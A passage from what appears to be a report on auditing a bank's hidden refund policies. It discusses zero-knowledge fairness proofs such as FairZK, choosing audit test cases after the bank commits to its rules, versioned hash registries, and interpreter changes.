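A proof about results is harder to evade. *FairZK* (2025) presents a system that proves a limit on how unfairly a hidden model treats different groups. For a model with 47 million parameters, the proof took 343 seconds. The system works from the model's parameters and summary information about the inputs, so the owner has no test cases to prepare for. It still depends on accurate summary information and a definition of fairness that suits the case.

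If the regulator uses test cases, it should choose them after the bank has committed to its rules. Luck and colleagues showed how a provider can prepare a model for a known audit, and they conclude that audits with public or reused test data are unlikely to be secure. Their forged training data also passed simple statistical tests meant to distinguish it from the audit data.

The same method could expose an empty policy. The regulator could pick 1,000 old refund claims that turned out to be fraudulent and 1,000 honest ones, and the bank could prove how many of each its committed rules would refuse. A policy that approved everything would refuse none of the fraudulent claims, and one that refused everything would refuse all the honest ones. These answers also leak information about the policy, so the regulator should ask for totals and not a result for each claim. None of this works for a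 rule in ordinary English that a person or an AI judge must apply, unless the proof also covers the judge.

### Keeping old versions

A customer may complain about a refusal a year later, after the bank has changed its rules 50 times. The draft therefore requires the registry to store a separate hash for each version and never overwrite one. If the bank could overwrite an old hash, the old proofs would still be valid, but nobody could check which rules they referred to.

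*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a similar arrangement for governments that read encrypted data under secret rules. The arrangement lets the public check that secret records follow those rules and prevents officials from backdating entries.

However, a hash cannot restore a lost document. If the bank deletes the rules or the random string, the registry proves only that some policy existed. An auditor could hold a sealed copy, or the regulator could treat a missing version as a breach in itself, which would give the bank a reason to keep even the versions that reflect badly on it.

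The inspector also needs the right version of the interpreter, because replacing it can change what every rule means without changing the rules' hash. The draft makes such replacements public and advises treating an unannounced one as if the bank had withdrawn its policy. Copies of the registry on other blockchains can lag behind, so the draft also lets each owner set a period during which the previous policy version remains valid. A rule that the bank abolished on Monday might therefore still lawfully approve a refund on Tuesday, which an inspector who knew only the date of the change would mistake for a violation.
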